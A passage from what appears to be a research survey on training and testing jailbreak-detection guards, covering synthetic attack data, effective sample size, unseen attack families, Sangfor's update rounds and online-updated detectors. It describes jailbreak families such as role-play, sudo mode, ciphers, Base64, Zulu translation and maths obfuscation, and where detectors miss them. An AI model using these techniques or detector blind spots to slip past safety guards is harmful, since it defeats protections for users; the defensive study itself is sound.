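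The curves for input and output guards also need separate readings, because only the input guard's curve measures how training volume helps against unfamiliar attacks. Output guards did better on the 5,681 unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the transformations were new only to the input guard. An output guard reads the model's answer, and a strange prompt doesn't necessarily produce a strange answer. When it does, the answer is often garbled and easier to flag.

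The plots show trends, but the text doesn't give figures for them. *Libra* (2025), which describes a guard for Chinese-language content, reports figures for general safety classification. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5% as the synthetic training data grew exponentially, so each further gain required multiplying the dataset. The synthetic data helped most when real prompts were scarce. A guard trained on synthetic data and then on the smallest set of real prompts reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for one trained on the same real prompts without the synthetic data.

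In their later paper on Anthropic's guards, Cunningham and colleagues tested a linear probe, a classifier that computes its score by adding up the protected model's internal activations using learned weights. They trained it on about 25% of their dataset and found that more examples didn't improve it. They didn't publish a new curve for the full-sized guards.

A linear probe has little capacity, so it could easily stop improving with more data while a larger guard continued to improve. The embedding classifier in RapidResponseBench is also linear, and extra synthetic attacks helped it much less than they helped the fine-tuned guard. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a developer who sees no benefit from more data should try a larger classifier before concluding that the data are useless.

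### How many independent attacks the imitations are worth

A thousand synthetic variations of one jailbreak share its peculiarities. If the original used a letter shift, nearly all the variations will too, and none will use the ASCII codes that the same attackers also use. In a sample of attacks from a thousand different attackers, ASCII codes would appear almost immediately.

Statisticians have a standard way to express this loss, which they also use when a survey interviews several people from each household. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how common some feature is in an attack family. Let σ² be the variance of the feature across independent attacks, and let ρ be the share of that variance that comes from the choice of observed example. All imitations of the same example inherit that share. The average over k imitations of one example then has a variance of

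σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Extra imitations shrink only the second term. The average over n independent attacks has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent examples:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, this approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand imitations are equivalent to 9.9 independent attacks, and ten thousand are equivalent to 10.0. If the developer has m unrelated observed examples with k imitations each, the total is m times as large. The table applies the formula to a fixed total of 1,000 imitations, divided as in RapidResponseBench.

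| Observed examples | Imitations of each | n_eff if ρ = 0.01 | n_eff if ρ = 0.1 | n_eff if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 200 | 334 | 48 | 10 |
| 25 | 40 | 719 | 204 | 49 |

The value of ρ depends on the feature. For the topic of the harmful request, ρ is close to zero, because the program assigns topics evenly and the imitations inherit almost nothing of the original attack's topic. For the type of encoding, ρ is close to one. The same thousand imitations can therefore count as nearly a thousand examples for learning to ignore the topic, but only about one for learning which encodings to expect. This fits the previous section, where the fine-tuned guard did much better on new requests than on altered strategies.

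The formula applies to estimating averages, and training a guard is more complicated. A guard that can already recognize Morse code may need very little training to treat encoded requests as suspicious. The calculation also assumes that the model imitates each example without adding a bias. If it writes every imitation in the same polite, wordy style, observing more real attacks won't remove that style from the training data.

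Research on synthetic text in general supports this point. According to the survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model that works from a few examples tends to mimic them and produce near-duplicates. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), by contrast, a model rewrote each item of a large real dataset once to remove toxic content, which corresponds to a large m with k = 1 in the formula. The rewritten data was slightly more varied than the original and far more varied than conversations a model had made up.

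In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make synthetic attacks more varied. They trained six generators in sequence, each to write disguised harmful requests that differed from those of the earlier generators, as measured by distance in an embedding space. They then trained language models to refuse 3,000 of these attacks and, for comparison, trained others on 3,000 plain rewrites. The table averages their results over five attack methods.

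| Model | ASR before training | After 3,000 plain rewrites | After 3,000 spread-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 53% | 46% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46% | 45% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 35% | 27% | 16% |

Both columns use the same number of synthetic attacks, but training on the spread-out ones worked better on all three models. The averages don't show that ReNeLLM still succeeded 68% to 92% of the time after this training. Liu and colleagues also trained the language models instead of a guard, and their generators differ from a plain rewriter in more than variety. The comparison therefore supports spreading attacks out, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from that alone.

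Using several models to write the synthetic attacks is a cheaper way to vary them. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several models can limit the loss of vocabulary that comes with such training, but the effect on safety was mixed.

### Testing for saturation

Imitations have saturated when generating more of them no longer lowers ASR. Peng and colleagues plot ASR from 0 to 1,000 attempts, but for the fine-tuned guard they give figures only for the two ends, 12% and 1.3%. Those figures alone don't show whether the curve flattened early, for example at 200 attempts, or was still falling at 1,000. The plot also stops at 1,000, so it can't show whether more attempts would help.

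A direct test would keep the observed examples fixed and train guards on, say, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 imitations of each. It would repeat the smaller sets so that every guard gets the same amount of training, as Peng and colleagues did, and set each guard's threshold to give the same false positive rate. A second series would hold the total at 1,000 and increase the number of observed examples. If results level off in the first series but keep improving in the second, the developer has enough imitations and needs more real attacks. If they level off in both, the limit is probably the guard or the model that writes the imitations.

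Each point needs several training runs because the result depends on random choices such as the order of the examples. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, changing the random seed typically changed ASR by about half a percentage point, and by more than a full point in the worst setting. Those runs used a different kind of defence, but a spread that large would hide the difference between guards at 1.3% and 1.0%.

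The test set also has to be large. If each guard is tested on its own set of attacks, it takes about 20,000 attacks per guard to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.3% and 1.0% at the 5% significance level. Testing both guards on the same attacks reduces this number, as does using variants, which succeed more often.

Test attacks can also be near-duplicates. The 5,681 unfamiliar attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers* all ask one of ten questions about chemical weapons, an average of about 568 attacks per question. If attacks on the same question had a correlation of only 0.01, their effective number would be about 850 by the formula above. Cunningham and colleagues reduced a related problem in their later test set of about 7,000 exchanges by using only red-teamers whose work had never gone into training, so no attacker's habits could appear in both the training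 and test data.

Developers can also check for saturation before training, for example by grouping similar prompts into clusters and counting them. If another thousand imitations add almost no clusters, they probably won't improve the guard much. *HarmAug* (2024) reports that its method of generating extra training prompts for small guards raised the number of clusters from 65 to 332. Ming and colleagues found redundancy more directly, by dropping 32% and 44% of the 4,000 synthetic samples in two rounds with no real loss of accuracy.

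But a model that keeps dropping the strategy or the harmful request will also produce many clusters, so more clusters aren't always better. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for fidelity, which is how close each synthetic text is to some real one, and diversity, which is how evenly the synthetic texts cover the range of real ones. In its tests on sets of synthetic maths problems with similar fidelity, models fine-tuned on the less diverse sets solved fewer new problems.

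For jailbreaks, the natural reference set would be real attacks from the same family that the developer found later and kept out of training. High fidelity with low diversity would mean that the model writing the variations is copying its one example too closely. A developer who has seen only one attack has no such set, and would have to wait for more attacks to learn how much of the family the variations cover.

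## Testing on attack families the classifier has never seen

A developer can't create training examples that imitate an attack until they have found it. When a new family appears, the classifier has to rely on what it learned from other attacks, and its miss rate on the new family determines how many of those attacks succeed before the first update.

Experimenters test classifiers on unseen attack families in two ways. In a leave-one-family-out test, they train a classifier on every family except one, test it on the missing family, and repeat this for each family. In a sequential test, they add families to the training data one at a time and test each version of the classifier on all the families, including those it hasn't trained on yet.

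With N families, a leave-one-out test gives only one point on the learning curve, at N − 1 families. A sequential test gives a whole curve, but only for one order of arrival. Retraining a production guard for every possible order is impractical even with six families, which can arrive in 720 orders.

### Leaving one family out

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, ran a leave-one-out test on about 1,500 English jailbreaks from two public collections. Their classifier was BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. When they trained it on a random sample of all types, it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. They then held out five types, one at a time.

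| Held-out type | What the prompt does | Attacks missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a part | 4% | 0.99 |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on unrestricted access | 0% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if jailbroken | 4% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason for breaking the rules | 8% | 0.99 |

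For ethical appeals, the share of missed attacks rose almost fivefold, while AUC barely fell, from 0.997 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. Suppose 92 of 100 attacks score higher than every benign prompt, and the other eight each score higher than only 87.5% of benign prompts. The AUC is then 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.875 = 0.99, even though a threshold strict enough to flag no benign prompts misses all eight.

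The two zeros are less impressive than they look. Hawkins and colleagues group superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking together as privilege escalation, and when they held out sudo mode, the two most similar attack types stayed in the training data. Ethical appeal has no such close match, so its 8% is the best estimate here for a truly new family. Holding out all three privilege-escalation types together would have given a second such estimate.

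Unequal family sizes also distort the test. Role-play is the most common type, with 112 of the 272 labels in the researchers' category table, so holding it out removes the most training data. Its 4% miss rate therefore reflects both an unfamiliar strategy and a smaller training set. Deleting the same number of attacks in every round could separate the two effects.

Ethical appeal has too few labels, only 10. Other classifiers assigned types to the unlabelled jailbreaks with just over 80% accuracy. That doesn't show they can recognize a rare type, because a classifier that never assigned the label "ethical appeal" would be right more than 90% of the time. Some ethical appeals may well have stayed in the training data under another label, which would make the held-out test easier than it should be.

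### How Sangfor turns 30 examples into 4,000

The clearest sequential record comes from Sangfor's update cycle, introduced in the first section. Between April and June 2026, Ming and colleagues updated a production guard with 1.7 billion parameters in six rounds, numbered v1 to v6. Each round began with a threat that the live guard had let through.

For a new jailbreak technique, a language model reads at least 30 examples and writes a set of rewriting rules. The set for classical Chinese has four: put the request into the old literary language, replace explicit words with allusions, wrap it in a story or an academic question, and add ornaments such as honorifics. A program then applies combinations of these rules to plain requests from Sangfor's own pool, which holds more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 benign ones. If s is a plain request and o₁, o₂ and o₄ are rules, a new sample is

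x = o₄(o₂(o₁(s))),

and it keeps the label of s. In the recipe example, the same letter shift would turn a request for apple pie into an attack and a question about train times into a harmless sample.

The 30 examples therefore supply only the form of the attack. The content comes from the pool and spans ten categories of harm, which helps explain how so few examples can support a training set of about 4,000.

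For a new harmful topic, the generating models imitate the examples directly, and every benign sample is harmless but close to the harmful topic. In the gambling round, one harmful prompt is a question about which betting system is more scientific, and one benign prompt is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

Next, the system checks the labels and runs the current guard on each sample eight times. If the guard is wrong even once, or its average confidence is 80% or lower, the sample counts as hard. The system keeps every hard sample and a fraction of the easy ones, then trains a new guard from the base model on all the samples kept in this and earlier rounds.

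The new guard is deployed only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any older one. If it scores below 90, the round is repeated with new data. A score in between triggers an extra stage of reinforcement learning that penalises the guard's remaining errors. The high scores after each round are therefore partly due to the procedure, since a guard that scored lower would not have become the next version.

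As the previous section mentioned, Ming and colleagues could drop a third or more of the samples at almost no cost. But their ablation isn't a learning curve over the number of samples, because it also changes which samples remain:

| Samples kept for the gambling round | Number | Attacks missed | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Hard samples only | 2,080 | 10.1% | 8.8% |
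| Hard, plus more easy ones from the weaker side | 2,980 | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Hard, plus more easy ones from the stronger side | 2,740 | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The "stronger side" is the label, harmful or benign, that the old guard already handled better. The guard with 2,980 samples blocked five times as many benign prompts as the one with 2,740, so the mix of samples mattered more than the number.

The role-play round shows a similar pattern, but keeping only hard samples lowers the score less than Ming and colleagues report. They give the guard trained on only hard samples a score of 89.37, about 9 points below their preferred mix. The detection and false positive rates printed beside that score work out to about 93.6, so the loss is closer to 5 points.

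The procedure failed on one of the 15 threats that Sangfor handled in those months, an attack in a language with little training data. Two rounds weren't enough, and the company's staff took over. Ming and colleagues blame the generating models, which write such languages poorly. A guard trained on synthetic attacks can't easily learn an attack family that the generator can't write.

### Scores before and after training on a threat

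Ming and colleagues measure performance with F1, a score that counts missed attacks and wrongly blocked benign prompts together:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of attacks the guard blocks, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of benign prompts it blocks. The researchers multiply the result by 100. The table shows scores on four of their nine test sets for every round. The researchers reproduced LogicBreak, a published attack that restates requests in formal logic, as an independent check on the maths round.

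| Version and newly added threat | Gambling | Role-play | Maths obfuscation | LogicBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0, original guard | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 | 71.47 |
| v1, classical Chinese | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 | 78.20 |
| v2, false territorial claims | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 | 70.80 |
| v3, dangerous safety advice | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 | 74.69 |
| v4, gambling | 98.61 | 87.33 | 66.61 | 74.21 |
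| v5, role-play | 99.03 | 98.44 | 68.67 | 77.30 |
| v6, maths obfuscation | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 | 92.36 |
| Blocking every prompt | 64.2 | 79.7 | 62.4 | 100 |

In maths obfuscation, an attacker writes a harmful request as a system of equations for the model to solve. The guard's score on this attack rose by about 11 points over five rounds of training on other threats, then by 28 points in the round that covered it. Its score on gambling rose by less than 8 points over three rounds of training on other threats, then by almost 39 points in the round that covered gambling.

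The last row, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, gives the score of a guard that blocks everything. On maths obfuscation that score is 62.4, which is higher than the original guard's. The rise from 58 to 62 could therefore come from the guard simply becoming stricter. Only gains beyond 62.4 require it to tell attacks from benign prompts, and Ming and colleagues don't give false positive rates for the intermediate versions.

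The gains also didn't follow the introduction of new jailbreak techniques. Classical Chinese, a disguise like maths obfuscation, left the maths score almost unchanged. The largest gain before v6 came with v2, which trained the guard on false territorial claims, a topic that involves no disguise. Role-play added 2 points. v5 scored 73.19 on maths before the extra stage of reinforcement learning. That stage improved the guard on all five threats it had trained on but lowered its score on maths, which it hadn't trained on, by 4.5 points. With one training run per version, it's hard to tell such a side effect from chance.

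Increasing the guard's size had a similar effect to the five rounds of training. Ming and colleagues repeated the process with a larger base model of 8 billion parameters, and its original version scored 69.74 on maths obfuscation, slightly above the small guard's v5. But on gambling, the larger model's original version scored 47.51, lower than the small one's. Gambling is a harmful topic rather than a jailbreak family. If a guard's training data never labelled betting advice as forbidden, adding parameters or training on more disguised requests would not teach it to block a plain question about betting.

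F1 also hides which kind of error changed. For two threats, the researchers give the separate rates for the original guard and for the version trained on that threat:

| Threat | Attacks missed, before → after | Benign prompts blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 57.4% → 1.1% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Role-play | 2.6% → 2.3% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

Training on gambling cut the miss rate about fiftyfold, but training on role-play hardly changed it because the original guard already blocked nearly every role-play attack. The original guard also blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play. The rise from 84 to 98 was an improvement for users, but it would look almost flat on a plot of attack success.

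Results on the published attacks can be compared more directly with attack success. Their test sets contain no benign prompts, so the detection rate can be calculated from the F1 score alone as F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction.

| Published attack | Related round | Missed just before that round | Missed just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS | Classical Chinese | 40% | 11% |
| DeepInception | Role-play | 20% | 4% |
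| LogicBreak | Maths obfuscation | 37% | 14% |

These attacks resemble the variants in RapidResponseBench in that they use a strategy the guard has trained on, but they come from a different source. The miss rate fell 2.6-fold to fivefold, whereas attack success on RapidResponseBench's variants fell more than 15-fold. The two benchmarks differ in almost every other respect, but Sangfor's results suggest that variants written by outsiders are harder to block than those an experimenter derives from the training attacks.

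The original guard missed 44% of LogicBreak attacks and v5 missed 37%, so five rounds on other threats removed about a sixth of the misses. The round on maths obfuscation then removed more than 60% of the remaining misses.

Sangfor sells this guard, and its staff built the test sets, largely from harmful prompts the live guard had let through and benign ones it had blocked. A guard will score badly on its own errors, and almost any retrained version will do better on them, so the early scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of the same threat. This could explain a good part of the slow rise before a training round covers a threat, but it can't explain jumps of 30 points or more in the round that does, after several retrained versions had barely improved.

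### Defences that need few jailbreaks or none

Other researchers report strong results on new attack families with almost no training on jailbreaks. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that learns to turn some of a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, up or down without changing the model's weights. They trained it on only 15 harmful and 15 benign prompts, then ran nine kinds of attack against five models.

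| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|
| None (undefended models) | 71.2% |
| 15 plain harmful requests | 96.44% |
| 15 jailbreaks written by people | 98.32% |
| 15 attacks with optimised suffixes (GCG) | 97.18% |
| 5 of each | 96.58% |

Plain requests without any jailbreak worked about as well as a mixture of three families. The gap of 0.14 points is no larger than the difference between repeated training runs. Increasing the harmful prompts from 15 to 60, still from the same three families, raised rejection to 99.05%. In this experiment, rejection improved with more examples but not with more families. The larger set also increased refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 10% to 13%.

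AttentionSwitch's numbers need some adjustment before anyone compares them with a guard's, because it isn't a guard and the undefended models already rejected 71% of the attacks. Training on plain requests cut the share of attacks not rejected from 29% to about 3.6%, an eightfold reduction. Six of the nine attacks also belong to one broad type, which attaches a string of optimised characters to a request. The request usually stays readable, so a model that has become quicker to refuse plain requests will refuse many of these too. The average rejection rate was 85% against attackers who optimised their prompts against the defended model.

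*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, MTK, that is built without any jailbreak examples. MTK compares the protected model's internal representations of a new prompt with those of 800 benign and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks the references by how close they are to the new prompt and records how far down the list the nearest benign ones appear. Ordinary prompts tend to stay near benign references from layer to layer, while jailbreaks tend to move from harmful neighbours towards benign ones. MTK flags any prompt whose path through the layers looks unusual. On the Llama 2 model, its AUC averaged 0.94 over ten attacks.

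*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), by a second team, tested MTK at the low false positive rates that a product would need. The team first set the threshold on curated instructions so that MTK would flag 5% of benign prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 12% to 27% of real users' benign prompts, depending on the model. After the team reset the threshold on real conversations, MTK caught 57% of attacks on Llama 2 at a false positive rate of about 5%, and 12.5% at about 1%.

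Some families went almost entirely undetected. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.94 for SAA, an attack that adds a template and a suffix to the request, but it caught only 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Nearly all the SAA attacks had scores just below the first threshold, so lowering it slightly made the detector appear to generalise perfectly instead of hardly at all.

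In the same study, Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 benign and 800 plain harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks, and tested it on 12 attack families. Depending on the model, it caught between 40% and 71% of attacks at the 5% setting and between 19% and 42% at the 1% setting. AttentionSwitch scored much higher, at 96%, but that figure also counts every attack the model would have refused anyway.

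### Why the results disagree

How well a classifier handles unseen attacks depends heavily on what it has to tell apart. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the internal activations of five models. The probes were 70% to more than 80% accurate on attack methods seen in training. When the researchers held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

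This is weaker evidence against learning from other families than it looks, because the probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a prompt was an attack. Every prompt in the dataset contained a harmful request, so recognising harmful intent couldn't help. The probes had to rely on features that make a particular method work, and those could easily lead to wrong predictions about another method. A guard that separates attacks from ordinary conversation can use harmful intent, which all attack families share.

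A classifier can recognise an unfamiliar attack by its intent only if that intent is visible. An ethical appeal or an optimised suffix leaves the forbidden request in readable English. A request in maths notation, classical Chinese or a cipher has to be decoded first, and a small guard may not be able to do that without training on similar examples. Languages with little training data pose the same difficulty. Translation into Zulu was among the families that Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors most often ranked well but missed at a strict threshold, and an attack in a low-resource language defeated Sangfor's procedure.

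A classifier can also succeed for a less useful reason, by recognising a writing style shared by all the families in a dataset. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks that Hawkins and colleagues collected include "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "ethical" and "DAN", the name of a famous early jailbreak persona. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that prompts may be recognisable as jailbreaks because they talk about the chatbot and its rules. This would explain why BERT did so well on new types, but this cue would stop working once attackers wrote prompts that never mention the chatbot. The researchers had also left out random character strings and attacks in other languages.

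The benign test prompts matter at least as much as the attacks. Hawkins and colleagues used ordinary prompts, which look nothing like jailbreaks. Sangfor's set for maths obfuscation includes harmless equations about preventing money laundering, and its role-play set includes a Roman fire chief who calls for an orderly evacuation. A classifier that had learned to treat equations as suspicious would do very well against ordinary prompts but poorly on Sangfor's maths set, because it would flag the harmless equations.

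A defence can also do well on every new attack family by refusing too many prompts. Obidov and colleagues used conventional fine-tuning on their five models with the same 30 prompts. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost the same share as with AttentionSwitch, but they gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of benign prompts, compared with 97.68% with AttentionSwitch.

The choice of decision rule seems to matter less than these differences in the tests. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, used the same embeddings to compare a trained classifier with a method that measures the distance to typical harmful and benign examples. Over 12 transfers from one safety dataset to another, the distance method was more accurate by an average of 1.59 percentage points. However, a new dataset also changes the topics, labels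 and benign prompts, so these transfers don't isolate the effect of a new attack family.

### When one family competes with another

So far, training on one attack family has either improved detection of other families or left it roughly unchanged. It can also reduce detection when the false positive rate is held fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with either ordinary harmful prompts or prompts shaped like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold to allow 5% false positives. Each figure is the share of attacks detected, averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

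| Protected model | SAA: ordinary → SAA-shaped references | Other 11 families: ordinary → SAA-shaped references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% → 70.6% | 55.5% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.9% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% → 32.4% | 41.7% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% → 100% | 55.9% → 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references raised SAA detection from almost zero to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by 6 or 7 points. On Mistral, they did not improve SAA detection and sharply lowered detection of many of the other families.

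A possible reason is that all families share one allowance of false positives. If a change raises the scores of some benign prompts, the threshold has to go up, and attacks from other families that scored just above the old threshold get through. MTK is especially vulnerable to this because it has no trained weights that could learn a separate pattern for each family. A fine-tuned guard can adapt more, and Sangfor's guard kept its scores on earlier threats as new ones arrived. But Sangfor didn't hold the false positive rate fixed and tested few jailbreak families that the guard never trained on, so a small loss on unknown families could have gone unnoticed.

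### Whether new jailbreaks reuse old techniques

More hopefully, truly new families may be rare. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that most new jailbreaks recombine techniques from earlier ones. The study extracts techniques from 32 attack papers published over two years and condenses them into a dictionary of basic skills. It finds that combinations of a few earlier skills can describe most later attacks, and that the descriptions improve as the dictionary covers more earlier work.

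For example, a user seeking a forbidden recipe might ask the model to play a grandmother whose recipe cards are written in a letter-shift cipher. A classifier trained on ciphers and role-play separately has seen both parts of this attack, but not the combination. Ten techniques can form 45 such pairs, so training on the ten could partly prepare a classifier for 45 attacks. The study therefore recommends training on many combinations of skills rather than on more examples of each finished attack.

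The steady improvement in the descriptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger dictionary that contains a smaller one can describe any new attack at least as well. How quickly the improvement levels off is more informative. Recognising familiar parts in an input already known to be an attack is also easier than blocking the attack without being told it is one. The skills might also be too general to help. For example, "puts the request in a fictional setting" describes a large share of jailbreaks, but also many harmless requests for short stories.

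Sangfor's results offer a small test of recombination. One of the four rewriting rules for classical Chinese wraps the request in a story or an academic question, so v1 had trained on fictional framing before it trained on role-play. In the classical Chinese round, its detection of DeepInception, the published role-play attack, rose from 70% to 75%. Recombination predicts a rise, but the later round devoted to role-play produced a larger one, from 80% to 96%.

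*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that defences that learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks how to steer a model's activations fail on attacks outside that set. It proposes simulating jailbroken activations directly, without knowing any jailbreak strategy. If new attacks were close combinations of old ones, a sufficiently varied training set should make such simulation unnecessary.

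A better experiment would combine the two procedures from the start of this section. The researcher would hold out one family and train guards on random selections of one, two, four and eight others, keeping the total number of attacks and the false positive rate the same each time. Repeating this for every family would show how attack success on unseen families falls as the number of known families grows, without depending on one order of arrival. The researcher would also record which techniques each held-out family shares with the training set. If guards stop unseen families because those families recombine known techniques, errors should fall mainly when the training set includes the held-out family's techniques.

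## Updating the classifier on a stream of attacks

A deployed guard receives attacks one at a time and has to classify each one before anyone can train it on that attack. Researchers can reproduce this order in an experiment by recording the guard's prediction on each prompt before training it on that prompt with the correct label, so every prediction is a fair test.

This predict-then-update procedure is the experiment closest to online-learning theory, where a learner makes a prediction, sees the right answer and adjusts. The theory's mistake bounds limit the total number of wrong predictions, which this procedure measures. Sangfor's six updates also form a sequence, but each used thousands of synthetic samples, so they can't show what a guard learns from a single attack.

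A learning curve measured on separate test attacks also gives an estimate of the total. Let m_t be the guard's miss rate after t updates. If attacks from a family arrive in random order, the expected number of misses among the first T attacks is

m_0 + m_1 + m_2 + … + m_(T−1).

If a guard misses 80% of the attacks in a family at first, 40% after one update, 10% after two and none after that, it will miss 1.3 attacks on average, however many arrive. This assumes that each update finishes before the next attack.

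### One update per prompt

Yang and colleagues used this procedure to test AdaptiveGuard, a classifier built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They first trained it on about 19,000 plain prompts, safe and unsafe. They then turned unsafe requests into ten types of jailbreak, including role-play templates, ciphers and translations into Zulu. For each type, they held out 50 prompts for testing and gave the classifier the remaining 50 or so, one at a time. They made one small LoRA update after each prompt, which took about 0.6 seconds.

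AdaptiveGuard took a median of 2 updates to reach its best detection rate (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard, which went through the same procedure, took a median of 4 (range 4 to 44). Since AdaptiveGuard's median equals its minimum, at least six of the ten attack types took only two updates. All of these counts are even, so the researchers may have tested the guards only after every second update, in which case some attack types may have needed just one.

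Few attacks of the easy types can get through, because if detection reaches 100% after two updates and stays there, the sum above is at most two. For both guards, detection improved most slowly on Base64 and Zulu, and it often levelled off below 100%, so misses would keep adding up.

The researchers restarted each guard from the same checkpoint before every new attack type, so these are ten separate learning curves. In another test, a single AdaptiveGuard learned all ten types in sequence. When it trained on every available prompt, it detected 100% of the test attacks of each type. When training on a type stopped as soon as detection reached 95%, it detected 98% on average, but 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu. Both figures are below 95%, so the guard probably ran out of prompts of those types before reaching the threshold.

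Yang and colleagues describe testing the guard after each update on the attack type it was currently learning. They take the sequential result as evidence that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but this test wouldn't show whether it had forgotten them.

### Learning an attack or learning a format

Every prompt in the stream was an attack, so a guard could reach 100% detection by learning to block everything. To check for this, Yang and colleagues also tested each version on 954 prompts in ordinary language (314 safe and 640 unsafe). AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on these prompts ended at about 85% and never moved by more than 0.4 points, so the updates seem to have had little effect on how it classified ordinary prompts.

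The F1 score needs a baseline, though. A guard that blocks all 954 prompts has an F1 score, for the unsafe class, of

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%.

When the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA, it detected 100% of attacks of every type, with an F1 score between 80.0% and 80.1% each time. If they calculated F1 in the usual way, the guard may have been blocking nearly everything. They present the result as mild forgetting.

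The 85% score is compatible with very different false positive rates. It fits a guard that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and blocks 17% of safe ones, but also one that catches 95% of unsafe prompts and blocks 58% of safe ones. The steady score suggests that the updates didn't make the guard worse, but it doesn't show that the false positive rate was low to begin with.

More seriously, the safe prompts were all in ordinary language, with no harmless requests in Base64, a cipher or Zulu. A guard that learned to block all Base64 text would detect every Base64 attack and do no worse on the safe prompts. Learning to block a format also seems much easier in two updates than learning to find the harmful request inside it. The fast learning curves may therefore partly reflect the guard learning to block formats.

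The toll-road company that Yang and colleagues worked with would lose little by blocking all Base64, but blocking Zulu would shut out everyone who writes in it.

### Which attacks reach the training set

AdaptiveGuard selects its own training examples. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures how far the prompt is from typical safe and typical unsafe prompts, relative to how widely the original training prompts are spread. If the prompt is far from both, the system flags it as unfamiliar and trains on it.

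The learning experiment used only the 992 of 1,050 attacks that this detector had already flagged. The detector classified the other 58 as ordinary, so they appear in neither the training nor the test prompts. These could easily be the hardest attacks to learn. Yang and colleagues had also already trained the detector on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection to separate unusual prompts from ordinary ones, which may have given AdaptiveGuard a head start over LlamaGuard.

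On a real service, the detector would also flag harmless prompts. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 33 of the 954 harmless prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the detector flagged harmless prompts at the same 3.5% rate, it would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 3,500 harmless prompts out of every 100,000 prompts. A guard that treated all of these as attacks would train mostly on harmless prompts, so a person or another system has to check the labels first.

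A check on the model's answers can supply some of those labels. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each incoming prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and each answer with a store of harmful answers. If the first check misses an attack and the second catches it, the system adds the prompt to its store of jailbreaks without changing any model weights.

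With no stored prompts, the input check detected 3.3% of attacks. After the system had seen about 90 attacks from a mixed set of more than 1,400, the check detected 80%, on average over three runs. If the attack types were about equally common, that is roughly ten attacks per type. Detection of types built on a fixed template reached nearly 100% after only a few examples. Detection improved much less for PAIR and a similar attack called TAP, both of which vary more in wording from one prompt to the next.

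The system learns nothing from an attack that both checks miss. Chang and colleagues tested a fully stocked version on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses, so the system could not learn from the other 84%.

That version wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, including 100 rewritten as role-play. This is closer to the test missing from AdaptiveGuard, but it covers only one format and doesn't show how false positives changed as the store grew.

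### Building a ten-month stream from votes

Real attacks of different types arrive together, and their popularity changes. Piet and colleagues tried to reproduce this in JailbreaksOverTime. Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them during 2023. Votes don't measure how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers had to model usage.

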